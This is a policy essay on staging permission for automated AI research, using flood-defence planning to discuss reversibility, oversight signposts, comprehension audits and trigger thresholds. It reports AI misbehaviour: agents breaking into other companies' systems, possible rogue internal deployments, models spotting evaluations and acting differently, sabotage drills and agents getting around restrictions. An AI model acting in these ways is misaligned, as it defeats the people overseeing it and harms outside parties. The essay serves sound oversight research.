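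Human skill fades more slowly, and people can recover it if they notice in time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. This suggests that newcomers may never acquire the skills reviewers need, though it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. In Anthropic's survey of its engineers and researchers, staff used its model most often for debugging and understanding the company's code, two of the skills tested in the experiments.

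Experts may be affected too. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code. This is one person's impression, but the change he describes would make it much harder to step back from stage 2, because the company would need people to review every task when few of them had kept up their skills.

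A successful permission becomes harder to withdraw as more businesses depend on it. Climate planners know a similar problem. When a town raises its dike, the land behind it looks safer and people build there, so a flood that gets over the dike does more damage and relocating becomes more expensive. A permission that has caused no trouble for a year would likewise attract customers, investors and suppliers who count on it continuing. Companies can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did for several weeks on government orders in June 2026, but doing so is more disruptive when more people rely on it. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Automated research accounts for an unknown part of that, but the figure suggests that a government would face considerable pressure if it tried to move the whole industry back a stage.

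Flaws in a model can pass to its successors. Toner and colleagues describe an employee at a leading AI company who used AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. If the tools had a consistent fault, such as rewarding answers that only look correct, a new model could learn it from hundreds of environments. Faults can also spread through the models that developers use to filter training data and grade answers.

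Suppose model A helps to train B, which helps to train C, and developers then find a serious flaw in A. Withdrawing A leaves B and C in use. To be safe, the developers would have to retrain from the last model before A, losing three generations of work and perhaps months of time. This is possible only if they have kept that older model and a record of which model produced which data. They also can't know how far back to go if they don't know about the flaw, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in trained models require retraining and may be impossible to detect.

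The final kind of lasting change is harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI paused its own model training afterwards, but the pause could not undo the break-ins. Such incidents are probably repairable, but an engineered virus or a complete loss of control over AI would not be. The AI Futures Project notes that loss of control would probably happen in many steps, and suggests early markers such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's data centre. Beyond that point, the reversal test is meaningless because nobody can carry out the reversal.

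### Keeping room to step back

When planners reserve land in case a dike needs widening, nobody can build there in the meantime, and the land may never be needed. AI companies would similarly have to reserve several things if they wanted to be able to return to an earlier stage.

The most important reserve is a working older model that people understood reasonably well when they built it, along with its code and training data. Companies also need more reviewers than sampling requires, and researchers who regularly work without AI, so that some of them can still take over. Contracts with customers should allow the company to switch to an older model at short notice. All of this costs little compared with a frontier training run, but managers in a competitive company would see it as waste and would likely cut it early. Permission should therefore depend on keeping these reserves, and auditors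 should check them.

### Where the pathway becomes a single decision

The times in this table are rough guesses. For stage 1, stepping back means doing the research without AI.

| Stage | Time to step back | Main cost | What may stay changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days | Slower research | Methods that others have learned |
| 2 | Days to stop, months or years to check past work | Output falls to what people can review | Unreviewed code, weaker skills |
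| 3 | Months, if developers must retrain | One or more generations of models | Undetected flaws, people out of practice at choosing directions |
| 4 | Unknown, perhaps never | Perhaps every model since the stage began | Successors that nobody understands, loss of control |

Theft or publication of weights would be permanent in any of the four.

Stage 1 can be reversed in practice, as long as reviewers understand what they approve. They have seen each result, so they know what the AI contributed and can continue the work without it, though more slowly.

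Stage 2 can be reversed in practice, but only if the company keeps the reserves described above. A company with spare reviewers, a recent trusted version of its code and staff who have kept up their skills could reverse it within weeks. Without these reserves, the company could obey an order to review everything only by stopping most of its research. The decline in review comments suggests that some projects are already moving towards this position.

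Stage 3, in which AI chooses the research directions, is reversible in principle but hard to reverse in practice. Refusing to approve a training run does stop the next model from being built. But the people who decide would rely on AI systems to learn what the run is for, what the experiments showed and whether the last model was safe. Selsam says his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". If those models share a flaw, the information about the flaw will be unreliable too. Returning to stage 2 would then require people to choose research directions in a field they no longer follow closely, using models they have just stopped trusting.

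Stage 4 turns the pathway into a single decision. Without approval of each run, several generations of models may pass before anyone checks them, and each may inherit the flaws of the one before. As in the option-value example, staging loses its advantage when a stage is likely to do irreversible damage. A government should therefore judge stage 4 as it would a permanent permission, on the evidence it already has, without counting on stopping later.

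That judgement may have to come earlier than the table implies. If people approve training runs in stage 3 without understanding them, the approval is a formality and the company is in stage 4 without anyone having decided to allow it. The government should therefore decide what evidence would justify stage 4 before it lets any company enter stage 3, while people still choose the research and can judge for themselves what evidence would be enough.

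## Choosing what to measure

Before a government lets a company enter a new stage, it has to choose the signposts it will use to judge whether the arrangement still works. Flood planners can rely mostly on the sea level, which means the same thing every year. Nobody has an equally good measure of automated AI research. The available figures cover what models can do, how much of the research they do, how much faster progress has become, and how well people still oversee the work.

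### What makes a good signpost

Climate planners want a signpost to be relevant, measurable, timely and reliable. Closures of the Thames Barrier are relevant and easy to count, but the yearly totals vary too much to be reliable and may not show a real rise in time. For AI, a signpost must also be hard to game, because the companies being monitored can influence the result.

Planners also need to decide who measures the signpost and on whose behalf. On the Thames, the Environment Agency takes the readings and ministers make the largest decisions, and neither gains financially from low readings. AI companies, by contrast, mostly measure themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures and divides the work among three groups. Companies would collect most of the data, since only they have it. Governments would set up confidential reporting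 and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Independent researchers would make estimates from public sources and design surveys and software that every company could use.

### What models can do

The best-known measure of ability is METR's time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone.

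In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. This measure is a fairly timely indicator because a model can pass a test before a company reorganises its research around that model.

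The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were off by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

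A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for them than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The horizon's main weakness as a measure for staged permission is that METR's tasks mostly have answers a computer can check, while choosing a research direction does not. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A regulator who relied on the 27-hour figure alone could easily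 overestimate how ready AI is to choose research directions, which it would do in stage 3.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. The index is harder for models to outgrow than a single test, because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

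Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a rise from 160 to 170 on Epoch AI's index is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. The index can still be used to rank models and detect a sudden jump. It is a weaker basis for limiting progress to a set number of points a year, because the strictness of that limit would depend on how Epoch AI happened to construct the scale.

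### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is a measure of use, and Anthropic produced it by having its own models rate the work on Epoch AI's automation scale. The share depends heavily on which level of the scale is counted. Bodkin and colleagues note that Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work.

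OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This figure is more relevant than a benchmark because the tasks are real, but it also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. For example, if agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them equal numbers of each, the success rate is 50%. If the agents then improve to 90% and 40%, and researchers therefore trust them with four hard tasks for every easy one, the success rate is still 50%.

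Chan and colleagues suggest measures that depend less on anyone's opinion of the work. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending, including salaries, that goes to computing power. This share should rise as AI replaces human work. A company's accountants can calculate it easily, but other things can change it too. If a company spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 80%. If the price of computing power then rises by half, the share becomes 86% with no change in automation. Inspectors could learn more from how the company uses its chips, particularly whether a growing proportion runs its own research agents rather than serving customers.

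Another measure is how researchers spend their time. Software on their computers would record how many hours they spend writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents and checking agents' work. A shift from doing research to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation, and a fall in checking time would be an early sign of weaker oversight. But the software would record the same time whether a researcher read an agent's work carefully or just left it open on the screen. It would also miss time they spend thinking away from their desks, and employees may dislike being monitored.

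### How much faster progress has become

Acceleration is the signpost closest to what people fear about the feedback loop, and the hardest to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also gives METR's two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

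An experiment can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Random assignment makes differences in skill less likely to explain the result. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured outcome, and compared two models rather than work with and without AI. If METR repeated the experiment with each new model and several kinds of task, it would have a useful series of measurements.

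Staff surveys take less effort but provide weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey of how employees used the company's model was little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

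### Whether people still oversee the work

Capable, heavily used AI systems are less dangerous if people can catch their mistakes and sabotage. Chan and colleagues therefore want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight research needs and what it gets. Fast, error-prone or deceptive systems widen the gap, while better monitoring tools can narrow it.

One proposal is to test oversight directly. In a copy of its research systems, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment, hide a weakness in code or manipulate an evaluation, and record how often its defences catch the attempt. This measures how well the defences work, but not how likely an AI system is to try such things without being told to, and the copy never exactly matches the real systems.

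Companies could also recheck a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, count the defects that reviewers missed and note how long each took to find. They could record real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and list the actions systems may take without approval. Each of these measures can miss something. Some defects may never be found, the incident count leaves out attempts that systems hide successfully, and the written list of permissions may not match what systems do when staff are busy.

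A regulator who monitors only the share of code changes that people review can miss a drop in how much reviewers comment. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. Yet by June 2026 the number of comments per line on such changes had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level. For changes with signs of AI use, it had fallen to 36%.

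### Comprehension audits as a limit

Bodkin and colleagues point out that most of these measures have no obvious threshold for excessive automation. Their comprehension audit is meant to supply one, because people either can explain their work or cannot.

The audit tests a team rather than an individual. Auditors choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model learns. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call them at short notice to a meeting that might last ninety minutes. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the contribution. The standard is lower for the results, where good familiarity is enough, than for the design and the code. People must answer without AI, but they may use it to find and display their work.

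Auditors look for what the team understood when it approved the work, so they check records from that time and discount anything people learned to prepare for the meeting. They can pass the team, pass it on condition that it fills a minor gap, or fail it. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work stops until it does. The team can appeal to a review board. Failing should not harm team members' careers, since people who fear punishment would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

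Since one failure affects only part of the research, a government would need a broader measure to decide whether a company may stay in its current stage. It could set a limit on the share of randomly chosen audits that end in failure. Lower failure rates take more audits to detect. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a team would fail on 25% of its contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it would fail on 5%, auditors need 90 audits to have the same chance.

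A company that would fail on 10% of its contributions still has about a one-in-six chance of passing 17 randomly chosen audits in a row (0.9^17 ≈ 0.17). Seventeen passes are good evidence that staff have not broadly lost track of the research, but weak evidence that they understand every important change. Auditors should also deliberately pick risky work, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

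No leading company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues admit that the grading rules are immature and propose a pilot in which failures would not yet restrict development. Skilled auditors are also scarce. The audits are still the most promising oversight signpost for a staged permission, because they test what the early stages depend on.

### When the signposts disagree

The latest values give very different impressions.

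| What it measures | Signpost | Latest value | Impression it gives by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | METR's time horizon at 50% success | Up to 27 hours | AI can often do more than three days' work |
| Use | Research at Anthropic that Claude leads | 26% | People still lead most research |
| Use | OpenAI agents' success on tasks of two to four hours | 46% | AI fails at most half-day tasks |
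| Acceleration | Anthropic's rate of progress compared with the past | 1.9 times | The feedback loop may have started |
| Oversight | Comments per line on AI-assisted code in open-source projects | 36% of the early-2024 level | Reviewers are losing touch |

The first and third rows conflict most. In METR's tests, the best models succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks about a tenth as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at a success rate of 80%. The horizon he derives from benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

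Part of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas a company's research depends on earlier conversations and unfamiliar code. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam's estimates add some error too, because he derives horizons from index scores rather than using direct measurements. Still, his comparison is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark result as a measure of how much research AI already does.

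A small change in the measures is only a weak reason to relax. If research follows Amdahl's law, the tasks that people still do limit its pace, and Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last of these could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measures. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research can then go ten times as fast as before. If AI also takes on half of the remaining work, its share rises only to 95%, but research can go twenty times as fast as before.

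Averaging the signposts would hide such problems. Each measures something different, so a plan should specify in advance which one governs which decision. Ability gives the earliest warning, use shows how far automation has gone, and acceleration usually becomes visible only afterwards. Oversight should carry the most weight in deciding whether to continue, because a company whose staff no longer understand its research is in trouble however fast that research is moving. Some combinations are worse than either reading alone, and Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work increase.

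### Problems that a tide gauge does not have

A test becomes less reliable as models approach the top of its scale. METR said its previous set of tasks was unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, so it had to create harder ones. The analyst's choices also matter more near the top of a scale. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) explains that correcting one modelling error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. Evaluators can prepare replacement tests early and run them alongside the old ones for a while, so that a change of test isn't mistaken for a sudden change in the models.

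Chan and colleagues report that leading models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour, so tests for deception or sabotage may make a model look safer than it is. More realistic tests help, but a capable model may still find clues that it is being tested. Records of what systems do in ordinary work are a useful check because they don't depend on a staged test. But they capture only the misbehaviour that someone detects, so a low count of incidents is reassuring only if drills show that the company would probably catch an attempt.

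AI companies also hold the data and benefit from a favourable result. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain and described a true figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was not false, but a difference of 0.03 matters when a limit is set at 2.

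Finally, once a company's freedom to do research depends on a measure, its managers have a reason to improve the reading without changing the research. They could reclassify "led" work as "collaboration", give agents easier tasks, or ask reviewers for more comments without giving them more time. Chan and colleagues expect that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Using several measures makes such manipulation harder, because a company that relabels its work would also have to explain why its research agents use so much computing power. Random selection and short notice also help, as they do in tax inspections, because the company can't predict what will be checked and has little time to prepare.

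### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these remedies require someone independent to have access to the company's internal information. Such access has grown quickly. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. Public benchmarks and company usage figures would not have revealed this.

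METR contributed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its later study of acceleration at Anthropic. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company, each on an agreed range of questions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

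Embedded evaluators can check how a company calculated a figure, ask to see the cases it left out and notice when practice differs from policy, but they can't always tell anyone else what they found. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether a conclusion depended on it. That is much better than silence, but it doesn't let readers check the conclusion. A government could partly solve this problem by receiving the full evidence in confidence. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting for some of the most sensitive measures, including the use of computing power and the role of AI in important decisions.

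Independence is harder to secure, because evaluators need the company's goodwill as long as access is voluntary, even if they take no money. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a company should not choose its own auditor and that auditors should rotate between teams. No current agreement includes tests of whether staff understand their work, but evaluators already working inside the company could begin a pilot soon.

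### Signposts for the four stages

Each stage in the earlier example relies on a different kind of human control, so its main signpost should show whether that control still works. The assignment of signposts below is a proposal that a regulator would need to test.

| Stage | Main signpost | Supporting signposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI does assigned tasks, people review each result | Defects that reviewers missed | Time spent on review, comments per line |
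| 2: AI runs projects, people review samples | Failure rate in random comprehension audits | Share of planned sabotage caught, agents' success by type of task |
| 3: AI chooses directions, people approve training runs | How far people can assess and change AI's proposals | Acceleration measured in two ways, real attempts at subversion |
| 4: AI trains its successors under general rules | None yet adequate | All of the above |

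In stage 1, time horizons and task success rates help planners predict when companies will want to move on, but they can't show that moving on is safe. That depends on whether reviewers catch errors while they still check everything. A company whose reviewers miss many defects in stage 1 has no good argument for letting them check only samples.

Stage 2 depends on people understanding projects they did not carry out themselves, and a comprehension audit tests whether they do. Drills with planned sabotage also check the monitoring tools, since staff can understand a project's design and still miss a few harmful lines of code.

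For stage 3, Chan and colleagues' survey of important decisions is a good starting point. Each time staff approve a training run, they would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. If people rarely change proposals, they may be approving runs as a formality, or the proposals may be good. Auditors could check which is true by occasionally inserting a flawed proposal and seeing whether anyone objects, provided they stop it before training begins. Acceleration also matters more at this stage, because people have less time to consider each run when runs come faster.

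Stage 4 has no adequate signpost because people would depend on AI systems to produce and explain the measurements. A rising benchmark score would show that the successors are more capable, and a lack of incidents could mean either that they are safe or that they hide their misbehaviour well. Until someone can tell those two cases apart without relying on the models, no measurement can justify entering stage 4.

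## Setting triggers early enough to act

Once a government has chosen its signposts, it has to decide at which values it will act. Each trigger must be set early enough that the signpost takes at least as long to reach the threshold as people need to respond. The right trigger therefore depends on this lead time and on how the signpost grows. For automated AI research, people know neither well.

### When change is steady

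In the earlier example of a town behind a dike, the sea rises at a constant rate. If *r* is that rate and *L* is the lead time, the sea rises by *rL* while the town responds, so:

trigger = threshold − *rL*

The town's dike works up to 0.5 m of sea-level rise. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, a barrier that takes thirty years to build needs a trigger at 0.2 m. Raising the dike takes ten years, so its trigger can be at 0.4 m. A town with a limit of 1 m could wait until 0.7 m to start on a barrier. Both towns need a 0.3 m margin for the barrier, because the margin depends only on how fast the sea rises and how long the barrier takes to build.

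### When the rate itself rises

The Dutch have examined what would happen to their national plan if the sea began to rise much faster. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Delta Programme appointed a Signal Group of ten experts to watch for developments that might upset the plan. The group soon warned that sea-level rise might accelerate. The programme commissioned a study of rapid ice loss in Antarctica but did not bring any works forward.

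The plan allowed for up to 1 m of sea-level rise by 2100. With rapid ice loss, the study's middle estimates were 1.1 m if warming is moderate and almost 2 m if it is severe. The researchers considered this unlikely but plausible. Until about 2050, their scenarios hardly differ from the plan's, so the tide gauges would give little warning. After that, a defence designed for another half-metre of rise might last ten years instead of 65. A large barrier takes twenty to forty years to plan and build, so the Dutch would have to begin the next defence before they had finished the current one.

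The Maeslant Barrier near Rotterdam shows how quickly a flood defence can stop being useful. It now closes about once in fifteen years, but it would close three times a year after 1 m of sea-level rise and thirty times a year after 1.5 m, which would block ships from the inner port for weeks. If the barrier needs replacing by 2060 and the work takes thirty years, the government has to decide by about 2030, before it can tell which sea-level scenario is unfolding.

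The study found that faster sea-level rise changes which measures are worth building as well as the dates in a plan, although the designers of the pathways method had expected it to change only the dates. A defence that fails before its successor is ready is a poor investment, so planners would have to either skip the small steps and take a much larger one while still uncertain, or rely on measures they can expand within a year or two, such as adding sand to the coast. But at the fastest rates, the coast would need twenty times as much sand as it does today. Under a less severe set of projections, defences built after 2050 would last 25 to 35 years instead of 10 to 20, but a barrier can take longer than that to build.

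Automated AI research could run into the same problem if models outgrow one stage before anyone has prepared the next.

### When a signpost keeps doubling

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, grows by doubling. If *d* is the doubling time, the trigger is a fixed fraction of the threshold:

trigger = threshold × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

The latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. If evaluators, officials and the company need twelve months to respond, the trigger has to be set at about 10% of the threshold. If they need only three months, it can be set at about 56%.

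Suppose a government concludes that its safeguards will stop working when models can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If it needs twelve months to respond, it should set the trigger at 16 hours. Public models have already reached up to 27 hours, so the government should have started responding by now. At the current pace, it has about nine months left before models reach 160 hours. If it needs only three months to respond, it could wait until models reach 90 hours.

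The 160 hours are only an illustration, and a real threshold would be hard to choose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, say it is unclear what time horizon a model would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They add that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

The doubling time has also been getting shorter. The first three figures in the table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by ryan_greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, and the last comes from METR. METR has since changed its set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

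| Period | Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 12 months | Trigger if the response takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 48 hours | 118 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 41 hours | 114 hours |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 25 hours | 100 hours |
| November 2026 | 110 days | 16 hours | 90 hours |

A regulator who needed twelve months to respond and relied on the long-run average growth rate would have set the trigger at 48 hours. At today's pace, models would go from 48 to 160 hours in just over six months, when the response would be only half finished. A regulator who needed three months would have made a much smaller mistake, so a short lead time also protects against a wrong estimate of the growth rate.

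### When growth feeds on itself

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 30% less time than the last. The doublings then take 3.6 months, 2.5 months, 1.8 months and so on, and their total never exceeds twelve months, no matter how many there are. A government that needs more than twelve months to respond could no longer set a useful trigger, however high the threshold.

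The general form of this kind of growth is d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+*a*). Here *A* is the level of ability, *c* sets the overall speed, and *a* measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If *a* is zero, the doubling time is constant. If *a* is positive, the time needed to get from *A* to a threshold *T* is:

(*A*^(−*a*) − *T*^(−*a*)) / (*ac*)

A higher threshold makes the second term smaller, which gains some time, but the total can never exceed *A*^(−*a*)/(*ac*). Setting this maximum equal to the lead time gives a limit:

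*A* = (*acL*)^(−1/*a*)

Once ability exceeds this limit, no trigger leaves enough time to respond. In the example, *a* is about 0.51, and today's models are exactly at the limit for a twelve-month lead time.

No real quantity can double forever. A shortage of chips, data or electricity would eventually stop the doubling, though perhaps too late to help the people responding.

The growth law matters more when the threshold is further away. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, models that can now do 27-hour tasks will reach 160 hours in about nine months. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, they will get there in about seven. For a threshold of 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of work, the estimates are 31 months and 11 months. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion can therefore still agree on a trigger for the next stage or two, but will find it much harder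 to agree on one for the last stage of the earlier example, in which AI trains its successors.

### Which kind of growth fits AI research

In a "software intelligence explosion", better methods alone would keep speeding up progress. Simple models of this include two opposing effects, since better AI supplies more research labour but improvements become harder to find. In the formula, *a* is the strength of the first effect minus that of the second.

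Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. A company with twice as much research labour but no more chips then finds improvements about 1.4 times as fast. If each doubling of ability doubles the research labour but makes the next improvement 1.2 times as hard to find, each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last. If the next improvement is 1.6 times as hard to find, each doubling takes about 13% longer, and the intelligence explosion dies out. A fairly small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody has measured that rate well.

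Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has built a toy model of such an explosion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model predicts superintelligence within about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. The model helps estimate how much time there would be, but it assumes that this condition holds, which is what people disagree about most.

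The forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their biggest reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which they convert to a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

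They used several methods, and these gave different dates:

- Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research that Anthropic's models do gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates don't depend on an explosion. A government that needs a year to respond would therefore have to start very soon even if *a* is zero.

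Triggers should be measured levels rather than these dates, because the forecasts behind the dates can change sharply. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Their forecasts had barely changed by August, but in November they moved them sharply forward because of one report. METR says that much of the evidence redacted from that report had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations who saw it were unsure how to put it together.

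Faster progress also doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Its speed could have doubled once, as AI took over coding, and then stayed constant. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have trained their models heavily. It found no similar speed-up on a fourth measure, but had too little early data to rule one out. IFP adds that a shortage of data could limit progress, and that gains on checkable problems may not carry over to messier ones.

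Computing power is the other likely bottleneck. Cotra assumes that a company with a fixed number of chips needs a hundred times as much research labour to find improvements ten times as fast. She estimates that AI may already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report. If so, limited computing power has considerably reduced the effect of automation but not eliminated it.

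METR's time horizons are consistent with mildly self-feeding growth. By a rough calculation from the doubling times in the table, each doubling since 2024 has taken 5–15% less time than the one before. If that continued, all further doublings would happen within two to six years. There is still time to set triggers, but less with every doubling. A careful planner would use the doubling formula for near thresholds, keep the lead time short in case growth speeds up, and not count on being able to set triggers for distant thresholds later.

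### False alarms and missed signals

The formulas assume accurate readings, but a signpost can reach its trigger by chance or stay below it while the danger grows.

The New Zealand researchers who recommended an early signal before the trigger designed both with this in mind. Their threshold was five storm tides in ten years of a size that now has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Such tides are too rare to give a useful warning, so the researchers counted smaller ones. The early signal was five storm tides in ten years of a size that now has an 18% yearly chance, and the trigger was five in ten years of a size that now has a 5% yearly chance.

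At six sites in New Zealand, the middle estimates for the start of these ten-year periods were 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold. The researchers were 80% confident that the signal would come before the threshold, but only 50% confident that the trigger would. A lower trigger would have been safer, but a council might then move people out of their homes decades too early. The same values also did not suit every location. In Zanzibar, where tides matter more than storms, the early signals are already occurring, while Galveston, Texas, where storms matter more, is unlikely to reach the same threshold before 2200.

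A regulator could similarly use a count of minor AI incidents, such as agents getting around a restriction to finish a task, to warn of serious ones. Minor floods can warn of major ones because the rising sea lifts small and large storm tides alike. Nobody has shown a similar link between minor and serious AI incidents, and the count would miss any incidents that models hid.

Haasnoot and colleagues grade a signal by the probability that chance alone could produce it. They suggest calling it strong if that probability is below 5%, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak between 15% and 25%. A weak signal can justify research and cheap preparations, while a large investment usually needs a strong one. They make an exception for projects that take so long, and prevent so much harm, that waiting for a strong signal is too risky.

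The choice of signpost also affects how early the signal comes. The researchers simulated a future with 4 °C of warming by 2100. In half the runs, a measure of rainfall shortage gave a strong signal by some point between about 2025 and 2035, while average summer river flow gave one about ten years later. Signposts close to the cause tend to give earlier warnings than those close to the damage, although officials often find the damage more convincing. For AI, this favours acting on tests of what models can do rather than waiting for serious incidents.

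Sometimes no trigger value keeps both false alarms and missed changes rare. Researchers tested a plan for the Afsluitdijk, the 32 km dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea, by calculating how often each possible trigger would lead to either error. With the rate of sea-level rise as the signpost, they could keep both errors rare if the sea rose faster, but not if storms became fiercer, because storms hardly affect that rate. They then tried to detect when the risk had fallen enough to allow a lighter dam. Data from one measuring station were too noisy, but adding four neighbouring stations helped. Where no trigger keeps both errors rare, they suggest that a single robust design may be better than an adaptive plan. AI regulators could test their triggers the same way, and pool data from several companies to reduce the noise.

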